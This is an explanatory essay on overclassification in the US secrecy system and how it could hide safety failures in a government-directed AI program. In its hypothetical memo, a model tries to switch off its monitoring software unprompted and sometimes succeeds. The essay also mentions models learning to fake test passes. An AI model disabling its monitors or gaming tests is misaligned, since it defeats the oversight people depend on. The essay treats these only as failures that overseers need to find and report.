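# Overclassification and the use of secrecy to hide errors: what it implies for a state AI program

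## What is overclassification, and how does a finding become a state secret?

Classified information is information a government has formally marked secret because its release could harm national security. People who handle it must protect it, and disclosing it without permission can be a crime. Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the official standard for secrecy, classifying it at too high a level, or keeping it secret long after the danger has passed.

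The American classification system is the best documented, and its rules come mostly from presidents. Franklin Roosevelt signed an order on classification in 1940 and later presidents have kept rewriting it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, while Congress has legislated mainly on narrower matters such as leaks and the identities of covert agents. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. The current order is President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which appears not to have been amended in 2025 or 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the small office that oversees the system, still cited it as the source of its authority in March 2026, in *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026). In September 2026, Lauren Harper objected in the Knight First Amendment Institute's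 *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that executive orders still govern nearly the whole system.

### The damage test

The three American levels differ only in how much harm an official expects from unauthorised disclosure. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. At each level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order does not define where "serious" ends and "exceptionally grave" begins, but an official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one.

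Original classification is the first decision by an authorised official that a piece of information is secret. Obama set four conditions for it. The official must hold written authority to classify. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence sources, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and installations. Finally, the official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the official must leave the information unclassified.

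An official may classify information that meets all four conditions but does not have to, so a secret can be lawful even if it serves no purpose. J. William Leonard, then the director of ISOO, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that over half of the information might meet the criteria and still should not be classified. Steven Aftergood, a long-time critic of government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, quoted the remark in *If in Doubt, Classify* (2008). Strictly, such information is not overclassified, because it meets the official standard, but Leonard plainly counted it as excess.

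Aftergood argued that the damage that would justify secrecy also has no precise, objective definition, so officials must rely on judgment and experience. This creates a difficulty for critics like him, he wrote in *Secrecy in U.S. National Security* (2021), because although everyone opposes overclassification in general, somebody will nearly always defend the marking of a particular item.

Few people ever apply the damage test, though. Derivative classification means marking a new document as secret because it repeats or follows from information already ruled secret, and it requires no original authority. People who do it work from earlier documents or from a classification guide, a program's written list of which facts are secret, at what level and for how long. The last government-wide counts, from 2017, were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or about 840 derivative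 decisions for each original one, according to Harper's piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The ratio is rough, because the agencies' data were so poor that ISOO stopped publishing totals after that.

To read classified information, a person ordinarily needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information for their job. For its most sensitive work, a department can add a special access program, which imposes further restrictions, commonly a list of named people who may have access. Normally only a few department heads and their deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal controls are not enough.

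### One memo, from draft to archive

A state AI program is a frontier AI effort (one that builds the most capable models) that a government owns or directs closely enough to decide what is published. This would include a defence ministry's own laboratory and a private developer whose contract gives officials the final decision on publication, but not a company that is only subject to regulation.

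On 2 March 2026, an engineer in the program writes a two-page memo about a failed safety test. In 50 trials, the model tried 11 times to switch off its monitoring software without being asked, and it succeeded 4 times.

The 11 attempts are evidence of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Misalignment can arise in training without any attacker or saboteur, for instance when the training rewards passing a test and the model learns to fake a pass.

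The 4 successes show that a safeguard failed. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what it does, or containing it so that it cannot reach outside systems. Misalignment and safeguard failure can occur separately, since a safeguard may hold against a misaligned model or fail when an outsider tricks a well-behaved one.

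The engineer now has to mark the memo, and opens the program's classification guide. One line in it classifies results of tests of the monitoring system as Secret for 25 years. So the engineer types "Secret" on the memo, marks the level of each paragraph, cites the guide, and adds a name and a declassification date. Obama's order requires derivative classifiers to respect the original decision, so the engineer only has to judge whether the memo falls under that line, not whether release would do any damage. If the guide had no such line, an engineer who thought the finding sensitive would have had to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which would have had 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

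When only a small portion of a document is classified, the writer must, whenever practicable, put that portion in an addendum or otherwise prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level. The engineer might then report the failure openly and describe the model's method in a secret annex. But this guide covers "results", so the failure itself is classified.

The official who signed the guide had already made the judgment about damage, perhaps before the model existed. That official must either have program or supervisory responsibility over the information or be the agency's senior official in charge of classification. The manager whose monitor failed may therefore be the person who decided in advance that the monitor's test results would be secret. Agencies must periodically review each line of their guides, but this requirement doesn't make them review individual memos.

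In October, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* on a pilot that applies AI to the department's classification processes. Aftergood had written in 2008 that nobody could ever program a computer to decide what to classify, because the damage standard is so imprecise. The engineer here only matches a memo to a line in a guide, which is much easier than deciding what to classify.

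If the work sits in a special access program, the memo goes only to the people on the program's access list, and an inspector with a Top Secret clearance cannot read it until someone in the program adds the inspector's name. Obama's order encourages any authorised reader who thinks a marking is wrong to challenge it. The challenger has a right to an impartial review, protection from retribution, and an appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, and the intelligence and national security staffs. But only someone who holds the memo can challenge its marking, and the access list keeps that group small. If none of them objects, nobody has to ask whether this memo needs to be secret between the signing of the guide and the first request from outside.

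Suppose a journalist requests the test results in 2028 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), whose Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified records. Someone at the agency that classified the memo must then decide whether the classification holds, and can justify it by pointing to the guide again. Aftergood singled out this arrangement as a flaw because the originating agency mostly judges its own decisions. The rule about significant doubt does not help much either. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009), Aftergood called such a presumption useless if the only doubts that count are the classifier's own.

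The journalist can also request a mandatory declassification review, and can appeal a denial as far as the interagency panel. The request must describe the document specifically enough for the agency to find it with reasonable effort, which is hard when nobody outside the agency has heard of the memo.

An agency can still classify an unmarked memo after someone has requested it, provided that it considers the document individually and that the agency head, the deputy or the senior classification official takes part in the decision or directs it. A late classification therefore gets closer scrutiny from senior officials than the engineer's routine one did. The same officials can also release information that still meets the damage standard if they think the public interest outweighs the harm, but Obama limited such releases to exceptional cases and left them to the officials' discretion.

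Even if the reviewer agrees that the memo need not be Secret, the agency might still not publish it. It can label the memo "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is sensitive but not classified. The order that created the category (Federal Register, 2010) required a public registry of the approved types, and *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026), issued in September, gives revised guidance for the program. The label alone is not grounds for denying a FOIA request, but in July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for power to withhold such records from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

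If every request fails, the memo should still be declassified on 2 March 2051, the date set for it. A general rule also applies: classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification on 31 December of the 25th year after their creation, here 2051, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. To keep the memo secret longer, an agency head must exempt it on the ground that its release should "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to do one of nine kinds of harm, such as impairing state-of-the-art technology in a weapon system or revealing current vulnerabilities. That test is stricter than the one in the guide, and the agency must notify the interagency panel at least a year ahead. The panel can refuse the exemption. If it does not, the memo may stay secret for 50 years, and in rarer cases for 75 or longer.

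Two things can prevent or delay the memo's release. If the National Archives does not appraise the program's test memos as permanently valuable, the automatic rule does not cover them, and the agency can destroy the memo on its ordinary schedule. Even if the rule does apply, the memo may join a substantial backlog. According to the Congressional Research Service, the backlog of classified records at least 25 years old exceeded 400 million pages in 2010. Harper described a related problem: the National Archives cannot declassify other agencies' records on its own authority, so it refers them back to those agencies, which may refer parts to several more.

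### Three motives behind the same stamp

In a 2009 *Yale Law and Policy Review* article on reducing government secrecy, Aftergood sorted secrets by the reason for keeping them. Genuine national security secrecy covers information whose release would damage security. Bureaucratic secrecy results from habit, caution or default rules, without a judgment on the particular case. Political secrecy is used to gain advantage or to avoid embarrassment, blame or legal exposure. In a close parallel, the political scientist David N. Gibbs gives three competing explanations of why governments keep secrets: external threats, bureaucratic politics and the wish to mislead their own populations.

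The memo could be a case of genuine, bureaucratic or political secrecy. The secrecy is genuine if the memo is classified because its second page describes how the model switched off the monitor, which could help a foreign service that had stolen a copy of the model or hoped to turn it against its owners. It is bureaucratic if the engineer simply found the line in the guide and copied the marking from last month's memo. It is political if the program's manager, having promised legislators at a budget hearing that the monitor works, reads the draft and tells the engineer to make sure it goes out as Secret, citing the same line.

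The resulting documents would all have the same level, reference to the guide and date in 2051. Even an original classifier, who must give a reason, need only cite one of the eight categories, and "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" would fit all three. The manager may also have mixed motives, sincerely fearing the foreign service while being relieved about the hearing.

Outsiders can often infer little about why information is kept secret, as one budget dispute illustrates. In October 2007 the Director of National Intelligence declassified the 2007 budget for the National Intelligence Program. The next year, the director's office responded to a FOIA request by saying that the 2006 figure was properly classified. Aftergood doubted that both judgments could be correct. The contradiction is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the office refused because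 it had considered the risk of releasing both years' figures, because a clerk followed precedent, or because someone did not want the figures compared.

In a later Harvard law journal article on secrecy under Obama, Aftergood argued that the principles of classification are too broad to give officials unequivocal guidance. Bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy, he said, then shape individual decisions. Obama's order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency, error or embarrassment. But the ban depends on the classifier's purpose, and nobody has to record the purpose of classifying the engineer's memo.

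## How much is overclassified, and how much of that hides mistakes?

People with access to American secrets have estimated that anywhere from 1 percent to 99.5 percent of classification is needless. Most of these figures are opinions from people who had read a great deal of classified material but had not sampled it, and who often meant different things by "needless". A few auditors and reviewers have checked documents in unusual parts of the system, and they also found many classification errors. Nobody seems to have measured how much secrecy hides mistakes.

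### Estimates from people who had read the secrets

In July 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the government could usefully cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent. The task force, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz, was weighing the harms of secrecy against its benefits. In a passage later quoted by the Moynihan Commission, which studied secrecy for Congress in the 1990s, it warned that classifying technical information may "do far more harm than good" by stifling criticism. Part of the reduction was to come from shorter periods of secrecy. Thomas Blanton, who directs the National Security Archive, a private group that obtains and publishes declassified records, told a House committee that the task force had recommended a five-year limit (*Testimony of Thomas Blanton*,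 2016). The 90 percent therefore includes information that deserved protection for a while, so it is a poor measure of how many markings broke the rules of the day.

In June 1971, William Florence, a retired Air Force official who had worked on classification policy, went further, telling a House subcommittee that releasing the information in at least 99.5 percent of classified documents could not harm the nation's defence. His criterion was close to the official damage test, so he was alleging that almost all classified documents failed the government's own standard. He based the figure on his long career and did not cite a sample of documents.

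Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, estimated that only 10 percent of classification was for "legitimate protection of secrets". *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's final report, also cites three other views. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees proposed new rules under which roughly nine-tenths of classified information would no longer qualify. ISOO had estimated for over a decade that agencies classified 1 to 10 percent of their secret documents unnecessarily. In 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general called the department's process "fundamentally sound" and denied that needless classification explained the size of its holdings.

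Blanton told the House committee that the Commission gave far more credence to McDaniel's figure than to the insiders' low one. The chapter doesn't support his claim. It lists all four views and warns that trying to quantify the problem precisely may be futile.

Two more figures date from the summer of 2004. In July Thomas Kean, the former New Jersey governor who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said, "Three quarters of what I read that was classified should not have been." Blanton gives this estimate special weight because Kean had read recent intelligence rather than old files. But Kean had read what one inquiry asked for on one subject, and he was judging it after the attacks, when some of it had presumably lost its sensitivity. In August Carol Haave, the deputy under secretary of defense for counterintelligence and security, gave a House subcommittee a round figure under questioning, saying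 that about half of classification decisions were overclassification. At the same hearing, Leonard made his broader remark that over half of the information should not be classified.

Informed people disagree this much partly because some count documents and others count information. The Moynihan Commission found that one intelligence agency had classified the entire agenda of a meeting because a single word revealed a secret relationship. A memo inviting employees' families to visit an agency was Confidential only because its signer worked under cover. Someone counting documents could call both markings correct, while someone counting information would call nearly all of the contents needlessly secret, since the agencies could have removed a word or a name and released the rest.

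People also apply different tests. ISOO's estimate covered documents that officials need not have classified under the existing system, while the House staff asked which documents would stay classified under a stricter one. An auditor using the first test and a reformer using the second could honestly report that 5 percent and 90 percent of the same documents were overclassified.

The high estimates still deserve some weight, because several came from people who had helped run the system. But the estimates that get quoted are a skewed selection, because critics of secrecy have repeated McDaniel's and Kean's figures for years and hardly anyone quotes the inspector general.

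### What reviewers found when they checked

The best measurement of error comes from an audit of records withdrawn from public access at the National Archives. In December 2005 the historian Matthew Aid wrote to the Archives about historical records that had disappeared from its open shelves. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) found that agencies or the Archives' own staff had withdrawn at least 25,315 public records over classification concerns, in ten efforts that began as early as 1999. The auditors sampled 1,353 records from five of these efforts. They judged that 64 percent clearly met the standard for continued secrecy, 24 percent clearly should not have been withdrawn, and 12 percent were questionable.

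The results varied enormously from one effort to the next:

| Who withdrew the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Improper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIA, from State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, after a researcher's collection appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| National Archives, at the Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
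| Federal Emergency Management Agency, at the Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row distorts the average. The emergency agency had released its 134 records in 1994 and withdrew them in 2002, when the rules forbade reclassifying anything properly released. The auditors therefore counted every one as improper, even if its contents met the standard. Those records are about two-fifths of the improper records in the sample, and without them the improper share drops from 24 to about 15 percent.

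The samples also underrepresented the Air Force, which accounted for most of the records withdrawn but less than a third of those sampled. Weighting each withdrawal effort by its size suggests that about 12 percent of withdrawals were improper and about 17 percent were questionable. The Center for Effective Government's *National Archives Reclassification Revealed* (2006) reported that more than 8,500 records should have stayed on the shelves. That is more than the weighted rates imply, even if every questionable withdrawal was an error.

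The audit was lenient in another respect. The auditors called a record proper if any part of it clearly met the standard, which raises the problem of the one-word secret again. About 45 percent of the records they passed in the CIA's online case qualified only because a CIA official was named on the list of recipients. Many of these records were unclassified when they were written, some about 50 years earlier.

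Neither the audit's 24 percent nor the adjusted 12 percent can be used as an error rate for newly classified records. The audit covered mostly old records that the public had already been able to read and that agencies had picked out for recall. The agencies' suspicions should have raised the share that deserved secrecy, while the records' age should have lowered it. In a message attached to the audit, ISOO's director (2006) wrote that the problems reflected challenges facing the whole classification system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as in effect a snapshot of classification across the government.

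The auditors found that the CIA had knowingly withdrawn harmless, wholly unclassified records from the State Department files so that nobody could tell which neighbouring records held the information it wanted to protect. After reviewing the first batch it had withdrawn, the CIA proposed to release 32 percent in full, but then withheld the whole batch, along with an equally large group of unclassified records. The Center for Effective Government reported that some of the reclassified documents contained embarrassing details about the government, which might point to another motive. The auditors had no category for embarrassment, so their figures don't show how often it played a part.

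The other measurements come from the interagency appeals panel, which has often overruled agencies that refused to declassify documents:

- In its first two years the panel opened 81 of 96 documents in full or in part, according to the National Archives' *Federal Panel Orders Declassification of Selected Cold War Era Documents* (1998).
- In 2002 it opened 67 of 101, as reported in ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communique for 2002* (2003). (ISCAP is the panel's acronym.)
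- By the end of fiscal 2015 it had reviewed over 2,400 documents and released more of over 1,800, about three-quarters, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017).
- In fiscal 2024 it opened 26 of 33, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

The panel's record is weaker evidence than Blanton suggested when he called it a "hard data point about over-classification", because "in part" can mean one sentence or nearly the whole document. The panel fully opened only 11 documents in 2002, about 11 percent, and 694 through 2015, roughly 29 percent. The share reached 61 percent in 2024, but on a very small caseload.

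The appeals are also not a random sample. A small group of researchers dominates the process, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), and experienced researchers presumably choose appeals they have a good chance of winning. But the panel sees few easy cases, because agencies have usually already refused to release each document. The reversal rate therefore describes contested refusals, and nobody knows how it would compare with the rate for classified documents in general.

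The panel also judges documents long after they were first classified. In 2024 it opened records on American involvement in Laos in 1961, in appeal 2014-030. In August 2026 ISOO announced the release of 38 documents in appeal 2008-026. The panel decided 14 appeals in fiscal 2024, and about 1,200 were waiting at the end of that year. A marking may have been sound in 1961 and pointless by 2024. Keeping it after that point is still overclassification, but the reversal doesn't show that the official who first classified the document was wrong.

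The reversals are better evidence about who should decide what stays secret. The panel's members work for the same government as the agency that owns the secret, hold the necessary clearances and decide by majority vote, yet they regularly disagree with that agency. Blanton concluded that taking the decision away from the agency makes a huge difference, which supports Aftergood's objection to letting agencies judge their own secrets.

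### The Pentagon Papers and Griswold's change of mind

None of these figures measures motive. As evidence of motive, critics of secrecy often cite Erwin Griswold, who argued for the government in the Pentagon Papers case and later said that classifiers mainly feared embarrassment.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam from 1945 to 1967. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 47 volumes held 3,000 pages of historical studies and 4,000 pages of government documents, and only 15 copies existed. Leslie Gelb and Morton Halperin, the officials in charge, marked the study "Top Secret—Sensitive". "Sensitive" was not an official classification. The magazine, citing the legal scholar David Rudenstine, explains that they added it to signal that disclosure could cause embarrassment. Officials rarely write that fear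 on the cover of a secret document. Still, the label appeared alongside the Top Secret marking and does not prove that the study was classified to avoid embarrassment.

Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, leaked most of it, and the *New York Times* began publishing it on 13 June 1971. The Nixon administration went to court to stop the *Times* and then the *Washington Post*. At one closed hearing, Justice Department lawyers insisted on covering the courtroom door's windows with brown paper in case reporters outside could read lips, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Unnecessary Secrets*. The Supreme Court heard the case on 26 June and ruled for the newspapers four days later.

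Griswold was then Solicitor General, the official who represents the government before the Supreme Court. He gave the justices a secret brief listing 11 items or sections whose disclosure, he said, would cause irreparable damage. He warned that publishing the study would offend allies with troops in Vietnam, identify CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia, expose successes in intercepting communications, and reveal military plans for Laos. He also warned that publication would disclose past American thinking about using nuclear weapons if China attacked Thailand, and that a breach of diplomatic confidence would harm negotiations over prisoners of war.

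The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* later checked each item against the documents and found several of them weak. The alleged insults to allies came from the four volumes on peace negotiations, which Ellsberg had never leaked. When the government eventually released most of those volumes, their roughly 1,000 pages mentioned Australia five times, South Korea twice and Thailand once, and none of the mentions was rude. The only clandestine CIA officer the study identified had already left the agency. The Laos plans dated from 1961, and the government printed them in full in its own edition of the study. Government censors also deleted a footnote about Soviet weapons from one volume but left the identical footnote in another.

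The Archive campaigns against needless secrecy and was writing with hindsight. Some of its replies are only arguments about what was likely, such as whether allied anger would have slowed or hastened the American withdrawal. It also acknowledges that the papers mentioned American monitoring of North Vietnamese radio, though it thinks Hanoi already knew. Even so, Griswold's brief contained factual mistakes that anyone with time to read the cited pages could have found, though the Court had taken the case only the day before he argued it.

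In February 1989 Griswold wrote in a *Washington Post* article, "Secrets Not Worth Keeping", that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication of the Pentagon Papers. He added that anyone with much experience of classified material soon sees that there is massive overclassification and that the classifiers' main concern is "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". He allowed exceptions for details of weapons systems and, for a short time, for plans and negotiations still under way.

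Griswold's claim about harm is fairly well supported. He was conceding a point against the side he had argued for, and the Archive's comparison mostly supports his claim. But he had left office in 1973 and might never have heard about damage to an intelligence source. We also can't judge from this episode how dangerous releasing the whole study would have been, because Ellsberg had held back the diplomatic volumes for fear of giving the administration an excuse to halt negotiations.

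The claim about embarrassment is much weaker. Griswold was describing the motives of thousands of officials, most of whom he could not have met, and he gave no count. His work would have shown him an unusual selection of secrets, because a Solicitor General deals with disputed documents and rarely sees routine ones, such as an invitation to a family day. He also didn't explain how he distinguished embarrassment from habit or excessive caution.

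Griswold's own case also fits his claim poorly, because the study ended before Nixon took office and the mistakes it described belonged mainly to earlier presidents. The officials who went to court were mostly not hiding their own errors. They may have wanted to deter the next leak or reassure foreign governments that America could keep secrets. Griswold's article is good evidence that an experienced insider thought embarrassment was a common motive, but it can't establish that embarrassment is the main one.

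### The Moynihan Commission

The fullest official study of American secrecy came from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created in 1994 and which ran from 1995 to 1997. It was asked to propose ways to reduce the amount of classified material and better protect the rest. It was the second such commission Congress had established by statute, and the first in 40 years.

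The Moynihan Commission's 12 members came from both parties and were not, as a group, transparency campaigners. Its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) lists Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat, as chairman and Representative Larry Combest, a Republican, as vice chairman. The other members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms, the political scientist Samuel Huntington, the future White House chief of staff John Podesta, and John Deutch, who was director of the CIA for much of the time the Commission sat. According to Blanton, their recommendations were unanimous.

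The Commission found that about three million people in government and industry could mark information as secret. Derivative decisions made up 94 percent of classification over the previous six years. Most of the people making them had little or no formal training, and some didn't realise they were classifying anything. Agencies had cut the number of original classifiers from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400, but this had not solved the problem, because one entry in a classification guide could lead to many derivative decisions.

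The Moynihan Commission also found that officials often classified whatever fell into an eligible category without testing whether disclosure would damage national security. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, one reply was "This is just the way we prepare our materials." The Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* estimated that there were 3.6 million new classification actions in 1995, nearly 400,000 of them Top Secret, and reported that more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old were still classified. The 1995 figure was very rough because agencies extrapolated it from samples taken at different times.

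The Commission described a persistent mixing of secrecy that protects the national interest with secrecy that increases officials' political or bureaucratic power. It did not estimate how often this happened. It had little chance of finding out, because it studied policies and procedures and chose not to examine particular secret operations, where hidden failures would be.

Moynihan saw secrecy as a form of government regulation, so the Commission's chief recommendation was a statute to govern it. The members also wanted classifiers to weigh the costs and benefits of each secret, and original classifiers to justify their decisions in more detail. Derivative classifiers were to be trained and to identify themselves on the documents they marked. The members asked the CIA director to define more narrowly the "sources and methods" that intelligence agencies may protect. They also proposed a single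 independent office to oversee classification and a national centre to coordinate declassification.

Members of the Commission introduced the Government Secrecy Act of 1997 to carry out the main proposal. That summer, Aftergood wrote in *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997) that the bill could be the foundation for significant reform, but that the sitting Congress had gone out of its way to oppose changes to secrecy policy. The bill never became law. Nearly two decades later, Blanton reported that most of the Commission's recommendations, including the directive on sources and methods, had produced no results.

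The declassification centre was created after more than a decade, but it cannot overrule the agencies whose secrets it handles. The Commission had recommended that limit, in Blanton's view apparently to satisfy Deutch. Some of the more modest proposals did better. Obama's order, for example, requires derivative classifiers to take training and identify themselves. In September 2026, Lauren Harper wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the call for a statute had been largely ignored.

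### Nobody has counted the secrets that hide mistakes

Newer figures do not fill the gap. ISOO's report for fiscal 2024, the latest annual report it had announced by early December 2026, covers inspections of five agencies. The inspectors found errors in 34 percent of 161 classified documents. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which can occur in a document that deserves its marking, so the 34 percent is not a rate of overclassification. The inspectors also found defects in eight of the nine classification guides they examined. At one agency, the training for derivative classifiers omitted some of the required material on the prohibitions in Obama's order, which include using classification to conceal errors.

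The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a case that looks closer to concealment. The Board, which advises the president and Congress, wants the government to release two sets of records from the 9/11 Commission. One is a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies reported about al-Qaeda and related subjects in the three years before the attacks. The other contains 17 interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. The Commission had wanted the records opened, and the Board wrote that their continued secrecy raises serious concerns about accountability. The records could well show what officials missed. But the Board attributed the difficulty of releasing them to wider weaknesses in declassification, including a lack of resources, and the evidence doesn't establish that anyone is keeping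 them secret to avoid blame.

Other cases look like concealment but have a different explanation. Blanton told the House committee about a 1980s White House email that one reviewer censored twice. The reviewer first blacked out parts of the middle, then, a little over a week later, blacked out the top and bottom of another copy. Both sets of deletions were supposedly Secret. The reviewer later reported forgetting the email between the two reviews and said that different subjects had been in the news each time. Someone who saw only one version might have suspected a cover-up.

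No known study estimates what share of classification decisions are made to hide errors. Such a motive is hard to measure because classifiers don't record it and may not admit it even to themselves. Researchers could take a random sample of formerly secret passages and check whether reports of failure were more common there than in comparable material that the agencies had never classified. A large difference would suggest concealment but not prove it, because reports of failure also tend to describe weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

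There can also be more concealment than overclassification. A manager can hide a blunder, such as the one in the engineer's memo, by classifying information that fully meets the damage test, and an auditor would count the classification as proper.

For a state AI program, the share of mistakes that officials classify to hide them matters more than the share of all secrets that hide mistakes. Suppose a program produces 10,000 classified documents in a year, 20 of which record serious safety failures, and its managers classify 15 of those 20 mainly to protect themselves. Only 0.15 percent of the program's secrets hide mistakes, and an audit the size of ISOO's 2024 review would probably include none of them. But the managers have concealed three-quarters of the serious failures. Researchers would have to estimate the share of failures concealed by starting with known failures and tracing what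 officials did with the evidence.

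## Why would officials classify their own mistakes?

An official may classify a report of a failed test to hide the failure. But most of the reasons for classifying it would apply equally to a report of a successful test. A cautious, busy or ambitious official would often classify the report whether or not it embarrassed anyone.

Goitein and Shapiro (2011) examined each of these incentives in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. They concluded that officials face many pressures to keep information secret and almost none to release it. They were campaigning for reform, but their central point, that officials risk punishment for releasing too much but not for withholding too much, comes from government inquiries spanning half a century.

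### Lopsided punishment

In 1956 a Pentagon committee chaired by Charles Coolidge found that superiors might severely criticise subordinates for letting sensitive information out but rarely criticised them for overprotecting it. Two years later a House subcommittee under John Moss reported that defence officials faced stern punishment for failing to use a secrecy stamp but no punishment for abusing it, even to hide "controversy, error, or dishonesty". The 9/11 Commission made much the same complaint in 2004.

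The rules had meanwhile become stricter on paper. President Nixon's order allowed a reprimand for repeated abuse, President Carter's added suspension and removal for knowing and wilful overclassification, and President Obama's also covers negligence. Yet as of 2011, Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that any classifier had ever lost a job, or even the authority to classify, for overclassifying. Most agencies would have struggled to identify the offenders. When ISOO visited 18 agencies in fiscal 2005, seven had no self-inspection program at all, and seven more had programs that didn't include reviewing classified documents.

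Colleagues seldom object either. In fiscal 2010, officials made nearly 77 million classification decisions, while people with access to secrets brought 722 formal challenges. Even if only a tenth of those decisions were wrong, staff challenged fewer than one in 10,000 of the wrong ones. Many didn't know they could. Those who did had no prospect of reward and might have had to complain to the official who made the decision. Going to the press is far riskier. According to the Brennan Center for Justice, whistleblowers who do so can face prosecution under the Espionage Act even if someone classified the information to hide wrongdoing.

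Moynihan's view of secrecy as regulation helps explain why this imbalance lasts. An ordinary regulation governs how people behave, so the government has to publish it, and since 1946 Americans have had a statutory procedure for questioning it and suing over it. Secrecy governs what people may know, and nobody tells them what they are missing, which is why Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* to the Commission's 1997 report calls it the "ultimate mode" of regulation. A factory owner who thinks a pollution rule is excessive can complain to a legislator, but a citizen who would object to hiding a failed safety test doesn't know the test took place. Officials therefore hear little demand to punish whoever classified it.

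### Time, standing and budgets

Classifying also saves work. To decide carefully, an official has to imagine what a foreign government might do with the information, judge how serious the harm would be, and guess when the danger will pass. Applying a marking can take a few clicks, and some computer systems offer a default level. Former staff of the Secretary of Defense's office admitted, for a study of national security reform, that under tight deadlines they had classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision was made.

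A high marking can also make a document, and its author, look important. Goitein and Shapiro report that a general once told an expert on secrecy that he read only Top Secret papers. A retired intelligence official had noticed colleagues using markings to keep their work from sinking to the bottom of the pile. Officials may therefore have a reason to classify even bad news that they want read. An engineer who wants the director to read a memo about a disabled monitor, for example, might do better to mark it Secret. The Moynihan Commission noted that many officials had held original classification authority simply as a measure of status. Moynihan (1997), in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, urged the Senate to stop secrecy from serving as "a badge of office or a status symbol".

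Agencies also use secrets against one another. Moynihan compared the government to a market in which an organisation gives up a secret only in exchange for something. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information so that staff at the National Counterterrorism Center could not see it.

The German sociologist Max Weber gave a more general explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1922). He compared a politician facing trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert", and said officials try to increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. He called the "office secret" bureaucracy's own invention and thought officials naturally prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and hence powerless. He accepted that diplomacy and military planning need real secrecy, but argued that officials'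 interest in power leads them to keep secrets far beyond those fields. Weber was describing a broad tendency, which he did not measure. If he was right, officials would want legislators to depend on their expertise even in a program with no mistakes to hide.

Officials have a more specific reason to classify failures. If the result of a bad test is public, any legislator, auditor, journalist or rival contractor can use it in the next budget fight. If it is classified, only people with a clearance and a need to know can use it, and many of them work for the program. In the 1950s, the government classified photographs showing that aircraft Congress had funded as heavy cargo planes had become plush passenger planes. When a member of the House Appropriations Committee wrote to ask about them, someone stamped the letter Secret. Weber observed that a business loses money when it miscalculates,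 while errors in official statistics have no direct economic consequences for the official responsible. Keeping an error secret may protect the official from all other consequences too.

### A small model of the decision

The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An official classifies a document when

p × L + e > q × S

The official's incentive to classify depends on p, the chance that someone later blames the official's openness for some harm; L, how much that blame would hurt the official; and e, the embarrassment that secrecy would avoid. The deterrent depends on q, the chance of punishment for overclassifying, and S, how much that punishment would hurt the official.

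Suppose that p is 0.01, L is 100, q is 0.001 and S is 10. The expected loss from openness is then 1, a hundred times the expected loss of 0.01 from overclassifying, so the official classifies even when e is zero. If S stayed at 10, the chance of punishment would have to rise from 0.1 percent to more than 10 percent before the official left the document open.

So the official would classify the report even if it contained nothing embarrassing. Raising e from 0 to 5 strengthens the reason to classify but doesn't change the decision. If one report in ten contains something embarrassing, the official still classifies all ten, so the share of embarrassing reports is the same among classified reports as among all reports. Someone who sees only the stamps therefore learns nothing about why the official used them.

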